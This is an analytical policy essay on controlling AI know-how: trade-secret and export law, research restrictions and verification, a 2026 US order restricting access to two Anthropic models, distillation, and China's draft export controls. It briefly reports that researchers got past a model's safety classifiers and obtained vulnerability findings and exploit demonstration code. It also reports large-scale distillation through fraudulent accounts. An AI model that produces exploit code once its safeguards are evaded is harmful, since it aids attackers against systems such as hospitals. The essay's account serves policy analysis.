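Tacit knowledge can be built into tools that people without it can use. In the early years of PCR, a method for copying DNA, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Laboratories now buy a machine for it, as Dennis describes. Much the same happens in AI. FlashAttention, published in 2022, speeds up a central step in Transformers by moving data around the chip more efficiently. Writing it took rare knowledge of the hardware, but any programmer can now use it with a line or two of code.

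A stolen training program is also more useful than a stolen bomb drawing, because engineers with enough chips can run it immediately, see what goes wrong and try again the next day. Soviet engineers had to learn to shape explosives and machine plutonium, and they waited years for enough plutonium to test a bomb. Engineers with a copied program gain experience much faster, so a lack of tacit knowledge should delay them less.

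Still, the largest training runs seem to require skill that isn't written down. Industry practitioners report that many ideas that work in small experiments fail at scale (Scher 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*), so someone has to judge which ones deserve an expensive test. Similarly, Stewart found that 3D printer operators need experience to set up the machine, even though a digital file describes the part completely. Tacit knowledge probably makes frontier methods harder to copy for a while but does very little to protect methods that are a year old.

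### Trade secret law and the Ding case

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Prosecutors said he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the files covered subjects including Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding founded a company in China called Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document that mentions experience with Google's computing platform and includes the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

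In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. For espionage, prosecutors also had to prove that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in August that they had not proved this and threw out the seven espionage counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade secret convictions stood, and each carried a maximum sentence of ten years. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison less a day.

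The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies. One of them, the start-up investor MiraclePlus, denies having invested in Zhisuan, The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports.

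Ding's copying was much easier to prove than his intention to help a government, and rules based on purpose usually have this problem. Trade secret law mostly avoids it, but that law exists to protect the owner's business. A company can publish its own dangerous training method without breaking the law, and so can a rival that works out the same method independently. The law also did not help recover the files in time. Ding had been uploading them for about a year, and he moved them to his own computer shortly before he resigned.

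### Foreign staff and basic research

Deemed export rules apply earlier, when an employer or university lets a foreign person see controlled technology. Scott and colleagues cite the case of John Reece Roth, an American professor imprisoned for illegally exporting data on plasma actuators, devices that control airflow over a wing. Roth broke the military version of the rule by letting a Chinese and an Iranian student work with data from a US Air Force drone project.

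Officials could use the same rule for AI know-how, but they would first have to put it on a control list. The US control of January 2025 listed weights but not training methods. If officials added the methods, a researcher who could not get a licence might take their skills to an employer abroad. Stewart notes that other states have been reluctant to adopt deemed export rules, partly because of the paperwork.

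Export controls also exempt "basic scientific research", which the EU defines as work "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim". This definition is vague. In 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier and his team altered a bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, and the Dutch government said he needed an export licence to send the paper to a journal abroad. He obtained one under protest and sued. A court sided with the government in 2013, but an appeal court set the ruling aside two years later on procedural grounds, without settling whether the exemption covered his work.

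Stewart suggests a clearer test, based on the nine-level scale that NASA uses to rate how close a technology is to working. Level 1 is a basic principle and level 9 is a proven system. Research might lose its exemption at level 4 or 5, or at level 3 if it concerned nuclear weapons. This makes sense for a rocket part, which takes years to get from the laboratory to the launch pad, but an AI method can go from level 1 to level 9 in weeks, because code that a researcher tries on a small model may go into the company's next large training run with few changes.

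American rules exempt research results from licensing if the researchers intend to publish them and are free to do so. This leaves the same gap as with weights, since a company could avoid needing a licence by publishing its method.

### What companies keep to themselves

Commercial secrecy is currently the main control on AI know-how. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. Secrecy requires no government spending and protects know-how before any theft occurs, but it may not last long. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that AI capabilities spread too fast for any country to keep a durable lead, and notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. That figure doesn't measure how much of the catching up came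 from published papers, from distillation or from people solving the same problems independently.

Some know-how also leaves with the staff. Former OpenAI employees, for example, founded Anthropic in 2021 and brought years of experience in training language models. California, home to most of the leading American laboratories, does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. Researchers who change jobs are not allowed to take files, but they can use their general skill, and judges have to decide which knowledge is a trade secret and which is general skill.

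Secrecy also keeps the government from knowing how companies develop AI. An agency that overestimates how much compute companies use, as most outsiders did with Claude, will set its threshold in the wrong place. A safety regulator might therefore want companies to protect their methods from thieves and rivals, while requiring access to those methods itself.

### The argument for restricting research

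Secrecy does not slow a company's own progress, because the company can keep improving the methods it keeps secret. Some researchers think governments may have to limit the research itself. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) examines what would make it impossible for governments to restrain advanced AI if they decided to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The paper's plan is to ban training above a compute threshold, move AI chips into monitored data centres, and have countries check each other's compliance.

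Better algorithms undermine this plan by reducing the compute needed for a given capability. Barnett cites estimates of this reduction that range from threefold to 60-fold a year. Governments would have to keep lowering the threshold, and eventually a dangerous model might need so little compute that someone could train it on a cluster too small for inspectors to find.

Eight high-end chips fit in a single server and, at the speed assumed earlier for each chip, perform about 10^23 operations in a year. If a dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations today, the server could reach it with a year's training after a little over six years of progress at the threefold rate, or after less than two at the 60-fold rate. This assumes that progress continues and helps small clusters as much as large ones, which is doubtful, but even the slower rate does not give a government much time.

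Barnett concludes that a halt lasting more than a few months would need restrictions on research that makes general AI more capable and on research into training one model across many scattered clusters. The paper considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, so it favours early action, but for now it recommends only preparations, such as tracking chips and requiring companies to report what their models can do.

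The argument depends on the premise that governments may need to prevent some models from existing. If that premise is right, the argument is hard to fault, because a compute limit gets weaker every month when research is not limited too. People who think society can adapt to each new ability, given a few months' warning, have much less reason to accept the argument, because they can let thresholds go out of date and put the effort into defences.

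### How much computing power discoveries take

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so limiting chips might slow research without banning any ideas. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tried to measure this using 36 pretraining innovations that went into two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or into the earlier models they were built from. For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations used to train every model in the original paper and recorded how powerful the hardware was.

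Five of the innovations give an idea of the range. The last column is what the operations would cost at the chip speed and the $2 an hour used earlier:

| Innovation | What it does | Operations | Hardware (trillion operations a second) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into tokens | 9.0 × 10^18 | 23 | $13 |
| Transformer | Basic network design | 4.0 × 10^19 | 85 | $56 |
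| RMSNorm | Keeps training stable | 1.4 × 10^20 | 149 | $190 |
| FlashAttention | Speeds up a central step | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 | $864 |
| ZeRO | Spreads training over many chips | Negligible | 50,000 | Very little |

A quarter of the 36 innovations took almost no computing operations to develop. They are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so researchers could show that they worked without training a whole model, although some needed a lot of hardware for a short test.

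Barnett then estimated how many of the innovations a cap on researchers' compute would have blocked. A cap of roughly 10^21 operations, the compute used to train OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, would have blocked only about half. That much compute costs about $1,400 at the same prices. Limiting researchers to eight Nvidia H100 chips would also have blocked only about half. Barnett infers that export controls on chips are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, which already have far more hardware than either cap allows.

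The estimates leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, both of which can take much more compute than the original paper. They also omit closed models and everything after pretraining, including the reinforcement learning behind o1, so the caps might have blocked more than half of the innovations. On the other hand, researchers with limited compute would have designed experiments that needed less of it. Counting innovations also treats them all as equally valuable, though some of the most important ones show their full benefit only in large training runs.

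The compute used per innovation also grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. If that continues, the typical innovation will take 10^24 operations by 2028, and a cap at that level might start to have an effect.

A cap would also restrict safety research. The GPT-2 cap would have allowed the Transformer, but not the filtered models that O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained. By the usual rule of thumb, each of those models took about 2.3 × 10^22 operations, more than 20 times the cap.

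### Checking that nobody is doing research

If chip limits are not enough, inspectors would have to look for the research itself. Scher, a colleague of Barnett's, lists 28 ways to do this and leaves open which research a treaty should ban. Known AI companies would be the easier ones to inspect. Software could scan all of a company's code and report only whether any of it implements a new training method, which would keep the details from foreign inspectors. Inspectors could work on the premises, as they have at American nuclear power plants since 1978. They would still have to check that the software had scanned all the code and that nobody had manipulated its results.

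Secret projects are much harder to find. Scher knows of no method that could reliably detect every cluster of about eight H100s. The best hope of finding a secret project is through its staff, since perhaps only tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, and the project would have to recruit some of them. Scher therefore puts most trust in intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. A treaty could reward whistleblowers, as the US securities regulator does by paying them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects.

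Another promising check is to look for the results of hidden research rather than the research itself. A hidden group that discovers a better algorithm on a few chips will usually want a large cluster to exploit it. If inspectors review the code for every large training run, they may notice an undeclared method. This check stops working once algorithms are so efficient that the group doesn't need a large cluster.

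Scher ranks the methods informally, without trials, and remains uncertain how easily countries could verify a ban. Scher considers some of the 28 methods weak, including lie detectors, which are unreliable, and signed statements from employees, which would not stop a competent cheat. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its former level, but calls the figure speculative. Scher also warns that governments could misuse the stronger methods to spy on people or suppress legitimate science.

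### Rediscovery and the forbidden list

Keeping an idea secret does not stop other people from having it. In the early 1970s, mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, worked out public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. GCHQ kept the work secret until 1997, but American academics had published the same ideas by 1977. AI companies can expect a shorter lead. OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o1 without explaining in detail how it trained the model. About four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, with a paper describing its training method.

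Knowing that something can be done makes it easier for others to do it. Dennis points out that anyone who builds an atomic bomb today has an advantage over the Manhattan Project because they know it is possible. The release of o1 similarly showed every rival that such a model was possible. Withholding research can also reveal that work is under way. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

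A ban on particular ideas has the same weakness, because officials have to describe what they forbid. Researchers could use a precise list to see what to avoid, but others could use it to find ideas to try. A ban on "improving general capabilities" would reveal less, but it would cover a large part of computer science and leave people unsure what was forbidden. It would also cover some safety work. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems from human feedback, partly to make them safer, and the technique later helped turn language models into popular chatbots.

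The US Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 avoids part of this problem. It lets the government block publication of a patent application that threatens national security, so officials only have to contact an inventor who already has the idea. To copy this for AI, the government would have to make researchers submit papers before posting them online, which is the kind of prior restraint that American courts are most reluctant to allow. A secrecy order would also have no effect on a second team in another country that had the same idea.

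### Whether AI can recreate withheld methods

Secrecy would protect a method much less if a rival could use an AI system to work it out. Scher reports that AI companies are already trying to automate their researchers' work, although people remain important to it. A model that could do the research alone would still need chips to test its ideas, and outsiders do not know how much a shortage of them would slow it down.

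A model with a leaked description of the method might still have a lot of work to do, as Soviet engineers did with Fuchs's drawings. If so, a leak would erase only part of the developer's lead.

But a state or a large company could pay for thousands of attempts, and would need only one to succeed. Once somebody publishes a method, later models can learn it from their training data, so a secret keeps its value only if it stays out of every public document.

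Until now a secret project has needed both chips and skilled people, and most controls on know-how act on the people. Visa checks, deemed export rules, interviews and whistleblower rewards all depend on there being people to hire, question or persuade to talk. If AI systems learn to do the research, Scher expects that a secret project will need only compute. Anyone who held such a model's weights could run as many copies as their chips allowed, so governments that wanted to control know-how would have to guard the weights and track the chips.

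## Access to hosted models and distillation: the US order of June 2026

A customer of a hosted model receives its answers, but not its weights or the know-how behind them. In June 2026 the US government used export law to decide who could use two of Anthropic's hosted models.

### The letter and the shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable went on general sale with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. Mythos has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defending computer networks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

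The government heard about this, and on 12 June Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. He forbade the company to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban applied to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign staff, but not to permanent residents.

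Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, who could have kept access under the letter.

Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June with a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. Fable stayed unavailable until Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and it returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The new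 classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often than the old one did.

Only a set of US organisations regained access to Mythos, and in late July National Law Review still described it as limited to approved US institutions. Lutnick had withdrawn the licence requirement, so that limit apparently rested on Anthropic's understanding with the government, which no outsider can read or challenge.

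Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. Its law firm, Spencer Fane, says in a notice titled *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the company dropped the case once access returned. No judge has therefore ruled on whether the order was lawful.

### Is using a model an export?

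The Bureau of Industry and Security can send a company a private "is informed" letter saying that a particular transaction needs a licence, without first publishing a rule. It has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to specific Chinese buyers. A letter covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

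Lutnick's letter cited two sources of authority. One is a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The regulation could support a ban on a buyer linked to Chinese intelligence, but it is hard to see how it supports a ban on a customer in Canada with no such link.

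Both sources also require an export, or a similar transfer, of something the department controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines an export to include sending an item out of the United States "in any manner" and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, the deemed export described earlier. Under the bureau's *§ 734.15 Release* (2016), a release happens when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals technology or source code, or when a foreign person receives either in speech or writing.

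These definitions give different results for different people. When the dentist in Toronto asks Fable a question, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers and only the answer crosses the border. A French student who uses Fable in Boston sees no more of the model than the dentist does, so it is hard to say that Anthropic has revealed it. But an Indian engineer at Anthropic's head office works directly with the weights, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that giving someone access to weights is probably a release.

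The bureau had considered similar questions before. In October 2008 a company asked whether renting out computing power over the internet was an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) replied that it was not, because the provider sent the customer no goods, software or technology, and that the provider did not have to ask customers their nationality. A 2014 case was closer to a hosted model because customers used the seller's own software on the seller's servers. The bureau's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) again found no export of software, even when foreign governments used restricted encryption programs, but warned that there might be an export of technology.

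The bureau issued these opinions to particular companies about particular facts, and it can change its mind. But cloud companies had based their compliance on the opinions for years, and the opinions were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. Writing on Mondaq, the law firm Mayer Brown called the new position novel. The law defines technology by what it is needed to develop, produce or use, and Mayer Brown noted that the letter never identified which controlled goods or software the models were needed for.

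The 2009 opinion mentioned a narrower power that seems better suited to hosted models. An American may not provide any service, controlled or not, knowing that it will directly help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Being aware that this is highly probable counts as knowing. A provider that noticed a customer working on a nerve agent and kept answering could break this rule without exporting anything. But the rule, as the opinion describes it, does not mention hacking, so it would not have helped with Fable.

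### The comparison with object code

The definition of a deemed export excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program. A company can therefore let a foreign employee in the United States use a controlled program, provided the employee does not see the source code or other controlled technology. Harvard Law Review draws an analogy with hosted models. The bureau does not treat releasing object code to a foreigner in the country as an export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it with a lot of work. It is therefore hard to argue that a model's answers release the model just because somebody might use them to copy its abilities.

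The analogy helps the French student more than the dentist, because the exception for object code applies only inside the United States. Sending a controlled program abroad is an export whether it is source code or object code. The analogy also depends on whether weights are software. The Biden administration's 2025 control on weights classed them as technology, which has no such exception. A simpler defence for the dentist is that Anthropic never sent the model to Toronto.

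Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could also have relied on the exclusion for published software. That argument looks weaker, because Anthropic had published a way to use the model but nobody could download the model itself.

Alan Rozenshtein (2026) thought the order had at least a plausible legal framework. His *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* separates three things the government might be controlling: the weights, certain dangerous answers, or all use of the running model. Export law fits the weights best and arguably covers some answers too, but a control on the weights would affect only some of Anthropic's staff. A ban on all use needs the further claim that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to stop the dangerous answers, which the company and the government disagreed about.

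### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress was already working on a bill to let the Commerce Department control remote access, which the House passed on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. Its sponsors were mainly worried about chips. Chinese companies that could not buy advanced American chips were renting them in data centres elsewhere, and the bureau did not regard this as an export, as Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains.

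The text of the US Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* is broader than that purpose. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than where the item is, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that this use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The definition is not limited to chips. If a model counts as a controlled item, both the dentist in Toronto and the French student in Boston would be accessing it remotely. The Secretary would have to inform two congressional committees of planned regulations but would not need their approval.

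Critics of the June order cite the bill as evidence that the department did not yet have this power. It is fair to infer that the House believed this, but courts give limited weight to bills that have not become law, and legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle a doubt. ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* reported on 17 November that the Senate had still not passed the bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach three other chip bills to the annual defence bill.

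Meanwhile the bureau used its existing powers to regulate rented chips. In mid-November it issued a rule that requires a licence to export advanced chips if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to rent out a large amount of computing power to companies that are based in, or owned or controlled from, China or another country under a US arms embargo. The export is the sale of the chip, so the bureau did not have to call the rental an export. The rule also rescinded the 2025 framework that had controlled weights.

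Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. That equals about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. At the speed per chip assumed earlier, they would take a little over a year to train a model with 10^25 operations.

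### What distillation transfers

The government's lawyers could still argue that providing enough of a model's answers amounts to transferring the model. The strength of that argument depends on what distillation can copy.

Developers first used distillation to make smaller versions of their own models. A large "teacher" model processes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a smaller "student" learns to match those probabilities. After "The capital of Australia is", the teacher might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 6% and every other token very little. The student learns both that Canberra is right and that Sydney is the most likely mistake. If p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's, training reduces the sum of −p × log q over all possible tokens.

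An outsider who uses a hosted model normally sees only the text it writes. In the formula, p then becomes 1 for the token that appeared and 0 for all the others, so the student learns less from each token. Developers use the same calculation to train a model on human writing. The hosted model's answers are very good training data because the outsider can ask for exactly the examples the student needs.

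Early distillation results were cheap but rather misleading. In March 2023 a group at Stanford spent less than $600 to fine-tune the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, and its answers looked similar to the OpenAI model's. A few months later, researchers at Berkeley found that models trained this way had picked up ChatGPT's confident style but few of its facts, and had improved little on tasks that the training examples did not cover. Most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, and fine-tuning on a few thousand answers cannot replace that.

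Reasoning seems to transfer much more easily through distillation. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained several smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, mostly worked solutions written by its R1 model. One of the smaller models, with 32 billion weights, solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition. The same starting model solved 47% when DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning instead, without a teacher. Presumably the starting model already contained most of the mathematical knowledge it needed, and training on R1's solutions taught it how to use that knowledge.

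Distillation does not give the student model the teacher's weights, architecture or training recipe, or the separate classifiers that screen requests to a hosted model. This creates a safety problem, because the student can acquire a dangerous skill without the safeguards that came with it. The student's developer still needs a capable model to start from, along with chips and engineers, so distillation helps a company already close to the frontier catch up faster but does much less for an amateur.

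### Distillation attempts and the remedies

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The same month, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning.

If each of the 16 million answers contained 1,000 tokens, they would total 16 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the training data for the earlier example model. Training a student with 40 billion active parameters on them would take 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (1.6 × 10^10), or about 3.8 × 10^21 operations, which costs about $5,300 at $2 a chip-hour. Neither the operation count nor the cost would come near a compute threshold. The text would fill roughly 64 gigabytes, while the teacher's weights might occupy a terabyte. Limiting outgoing traffic slows the theft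 of weights, but it would not help against distillation because the company's business is sending out answers.

These accusations rest on the developers' own logs, which record each account's requests but not what anyone did with the answers. Comparing finished models doesn't settle whether distillation took place either. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on a major coding leaderboard when Moonshot released it on 16 July, according to National Law Review, but a company could reach that score through distillation, its own reinforcement learning or both. Even a model that outputs that it is Claude may do so only because its training data included a lot of Claude's writing from the public internet.

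To guard against distillation, companies generally forbid customers in their terms of service to use answers to build competing models. They also watch for unusual patterns of use and close the accounts responsible. OpenAI has shown users only a summary of o1's reasoning since its release, partly for competitive reasons. Hiding the reasoning keeps the most useful part of the answer from a student model, but it also makes it harder for honest customers to check the model's work. Most defences have a similar drawback, because an answer that explains a problem well to a person is also good training data for a student model.

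The law offers developers little help against distillation. A contract is difficult to enforce against a company in China that signed up under another name, and copyright may not protect a model's answers, because no human wrote them. A bill in Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Attacks Act (H.R. 8283), is aimed at this gap. Many businesses use a large model, with permission, to train a small one for sorting email. Any law on distillation has to allow this, so whether the developer gave permission is a better test than which technique was used. A law could punish a distiller by cutting it off from American customers and suppliers, but that would not remove the capabilities the student model had already gained.

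Distillation is a good reason to control access to a hosted model, but not every use is a transfer. The answer to the dentist's single question gives away almost nothing, while the answers to 16 million carefully chosen questions may give away a lot. A rule aimed at distillation would therefore depend on the volume and pattern of requests, which the companies also look at. Lutnick's letter mentioned neither. One news report claimed that officials also worried about a China-linked group that had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that the report had only one source, and that Anthropic says the government never raised the matter.

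### Answers that contain controlled information

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that, under existing law, a model's individual answer can be an export even if access to the model is not. The rules on military and dual-use technology cover information needed to design or make controlled items, whether an engineer or a machine wrote it. The bureau's 2014 warning about technology fits this reading.

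The Law Reform Institute tested models from four leading American developers with the help of a specialist in military export rules. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category of weapon or military equipment. The testers asked plain questions and did not try to get around the safeguards. They did not build anything from the answers, so some of the information may have been wrong. The institute has not said which categories it tested.

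Much of the information a model can provide comes from public web pages, and the exclusion for published information covers an answer that repeats them. It may not cover an answer that combines scattered facts into a design nobody has published. Public access to the model does not by itself make an answer published, because each answer goes to one person.

Someone must then be the exporter. Since it cannot be the foreign user who receives the information, the most defensible choice, according to Just Security, is the company that runs the model. Civil liability under export law does not require fault, so a company could owe a penalty even if the user had tricked the model. Developers may already be breaking the law without knowing it.

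Complying would be very difficult. An expert can take hours to decide whether a document is controlled, while a model answers in seconds. The decision also depends on the user's nationality and location. The same explanation might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, need one for a South African in Texas and be forbidden for a Russian in Russia. A company that blocked everything doubtful would make its model useless to much of the aerospace industry.

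Just Security recommends that the government concentrate on the most sensitive subjects, accept that filters will sometimes fail, and consider whether foreign models give the same answers. This approach seems a better use of export law than banning a whole model, because it targets the harmful information. The hacking rules described earlier already control technology for developing intrusion software, with exceptions for people fixing a flaw, and some of Mythos's answers might well fall under those rules. But the June letter did not refer to any particular answers, and the bureau could not have licensed answers one by one.

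Developers can do more about their own staff, who may use models that do not yet have safeguards. Universities and defence companies already have plans for handling controlled technology that combine staff screening, training, restricted access and records of use. An AI company could log what employees ask an unreleased model and review the sensitive cases, without excluding foreign engineers from the work.

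### The case for the order

David Sacks, giving the government's account, said a trusted partner of both sides had shown that a user could get past Fable's safeguards and obtain something close to a working cyber weapon. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House committee in July that the government had based the order on its own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026).

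If that account is right, waiting would have been reckless. An attacker needs a hosted model for only a few hours to find a flaw in a hospital's software, and cutting off access later does not repair the damage. Writing a regulation takes months. A mistaken suspension is also fairly easy to reverse, as Lutnick showed when he lifted this one after 18 days. These are good reasons to let the government act quickly on incomplete evidence, provided the suspension is short.

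Anthropic disputed the facts, saying that every model it tested, including its small and much older Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of the one exploit, and that the technique gave no access to Mythos's distinctive abilities. It also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre, which Kessler had named as the place where the department assesses models, judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The letter gave no reasons, so outsiders can't tell how the order can be reconciled with the researchers' assessment.

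Hoefer distinguishes two tests that a government might apply. The first is whether a model gives an adversary something it could not get elsewhere, and the second is only whether the model has a dangerous ability. Anthropic's defence relies on the first test. The second is easier to administer, and its supporters say that nobody can take back an ability once it has spread. That argument is strong for published weights but weaker for a hosted model, because the provider can shut the model down if later evidence shows it is dangerous.

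Critics objected most to the procedure. Kessler confirmed that no other department had reviewed the letter, and said the law did not require such a review. A writer for War on the Rocks argued that even a sound technical case needs to be evaluated in a trusted and standardised way. The Pentagon had already tried to blacklist Anthropic in February, which made it easy to suspect a grudge. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a statute with clear standards. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power, with its time limits and hearings, would meet part of this demand.

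*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that the order taught foreign customers not to depend on American AI. It notes that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised that nobody could cut off access to it. Z.ai must have trained the model well before then, so the timing is evidence of good marketing rather than of the policy backfiring. The broader worry about losing foreign customers is still reasonable. At the G7 summit that month, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that a country able to cut off access overnight would also hurt its own AI companies.

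The ban kept some of the people best placed to repair Fable's safeguards away from the model. Graylin and Rosenwasser also say that it locked most of the American laboratories' engineers out of their own models, because up to 70% of technical staff are foreign-born. That is an overstatement, because many of those engineers are citizens or permanent residents, and the ban did not apply to them.

The order's clearest fault was that it restricted access by nationality, when officials were worried about people who get around safeguards to attack computers. As written, the letter cut off a Japanese bank's security team but let an American criminal keep using Fable. The dispute was resolved with a better classifier, which works the same way for users of any nationality.

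The episode may have changed companies' behaviour anyway. An executive order of 2 June had invited developers to show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. The scheme is still formally voluntary, but Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part. At the government's request, OpenAI released a new model first to a small group of partners.

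### Knowing the customer

Access has most of the properties of a governable target. The provider records every request, so it can count them, and it can limit what each customer does. It can withdraw access within hours, as Anthropic did in June. But it cannot take back answers already given or control student models trained on them.

Identifying the right people is much harder. Anthropic knew its customers' email addresses and payment details, but these do not reveal nationality. It could ask everyone for a passport, but that would drive away many users and leave it with a collection of identity documents valuable to thieves. Users of business accounts are even harder to identify, because a bank in London may have staff from 80 countries using one account. Anthropic also sells its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which have customers of their own.

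Rules about companies are easier to apply than rules about people, because companies have registered addresses and owners. But a Chinese group can open an account through a subsidiary in Singapore, which would pass a location check because it has a local address and a local bank. In September 2025 Anthropic said that companies controlled from China and other places it does not serve were reaching its models through subsidiaries abroad. It barred any company more than half owned from such a place, wherever the company operated.

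Ownership can be difficult to measure. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a software firm there. Multiplying the shares gives the Chinese company only 36% of the firm, but it controls the firm because it can outvote the other shareholders at each level. A lawful local business and a front for its parent may have identical ownership charts, so the provider also has to look at how the account is being used.

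The November rule on rented chips gives some of this work to suppliers, who must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers are based in or controlled from the listed countries, and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. This is practical when a supplier sells thousands of chips to a few dozen data centres. A model provider with hundreds of millions of users could limit these checks to those who send the most requests or ask for the least restricted models. Anthropic had effectively done this with Mythos before the letter arrived, by giving it only to partners it knew.

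## China's October 2026 draft: weights and know-how in one rule

The US export control of January 2025 covered model weights but not the methods for producing them. On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed to control both. Announcement 48, from the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology, would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of controlled technology exports: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. The draft would ban the export of 14 of them and require a licence for the other 26.

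The bans and licences are still proposals, but since the day of the announcement, companies have had to register any export of the 40 technologies beforehand. They must also register exports that were already under way. Registration is a filing, not a request for approval, according to National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026). ChinaTalk (2026) finds no precedent for the requirement in earlier revisions and interprets it as a way for the government to collect data before deciding what to license.

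### From TikTok's algorithm to large models

The catalogue dates from 2001. The 2025 revision added a method of preparing battery cathode materials and dropped an entry on traditional Chinese architecture, according to Xinhua's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls*. Most of the recent additions concerned rare earths, magnets and batteries, where other countries depend on Chinese production.

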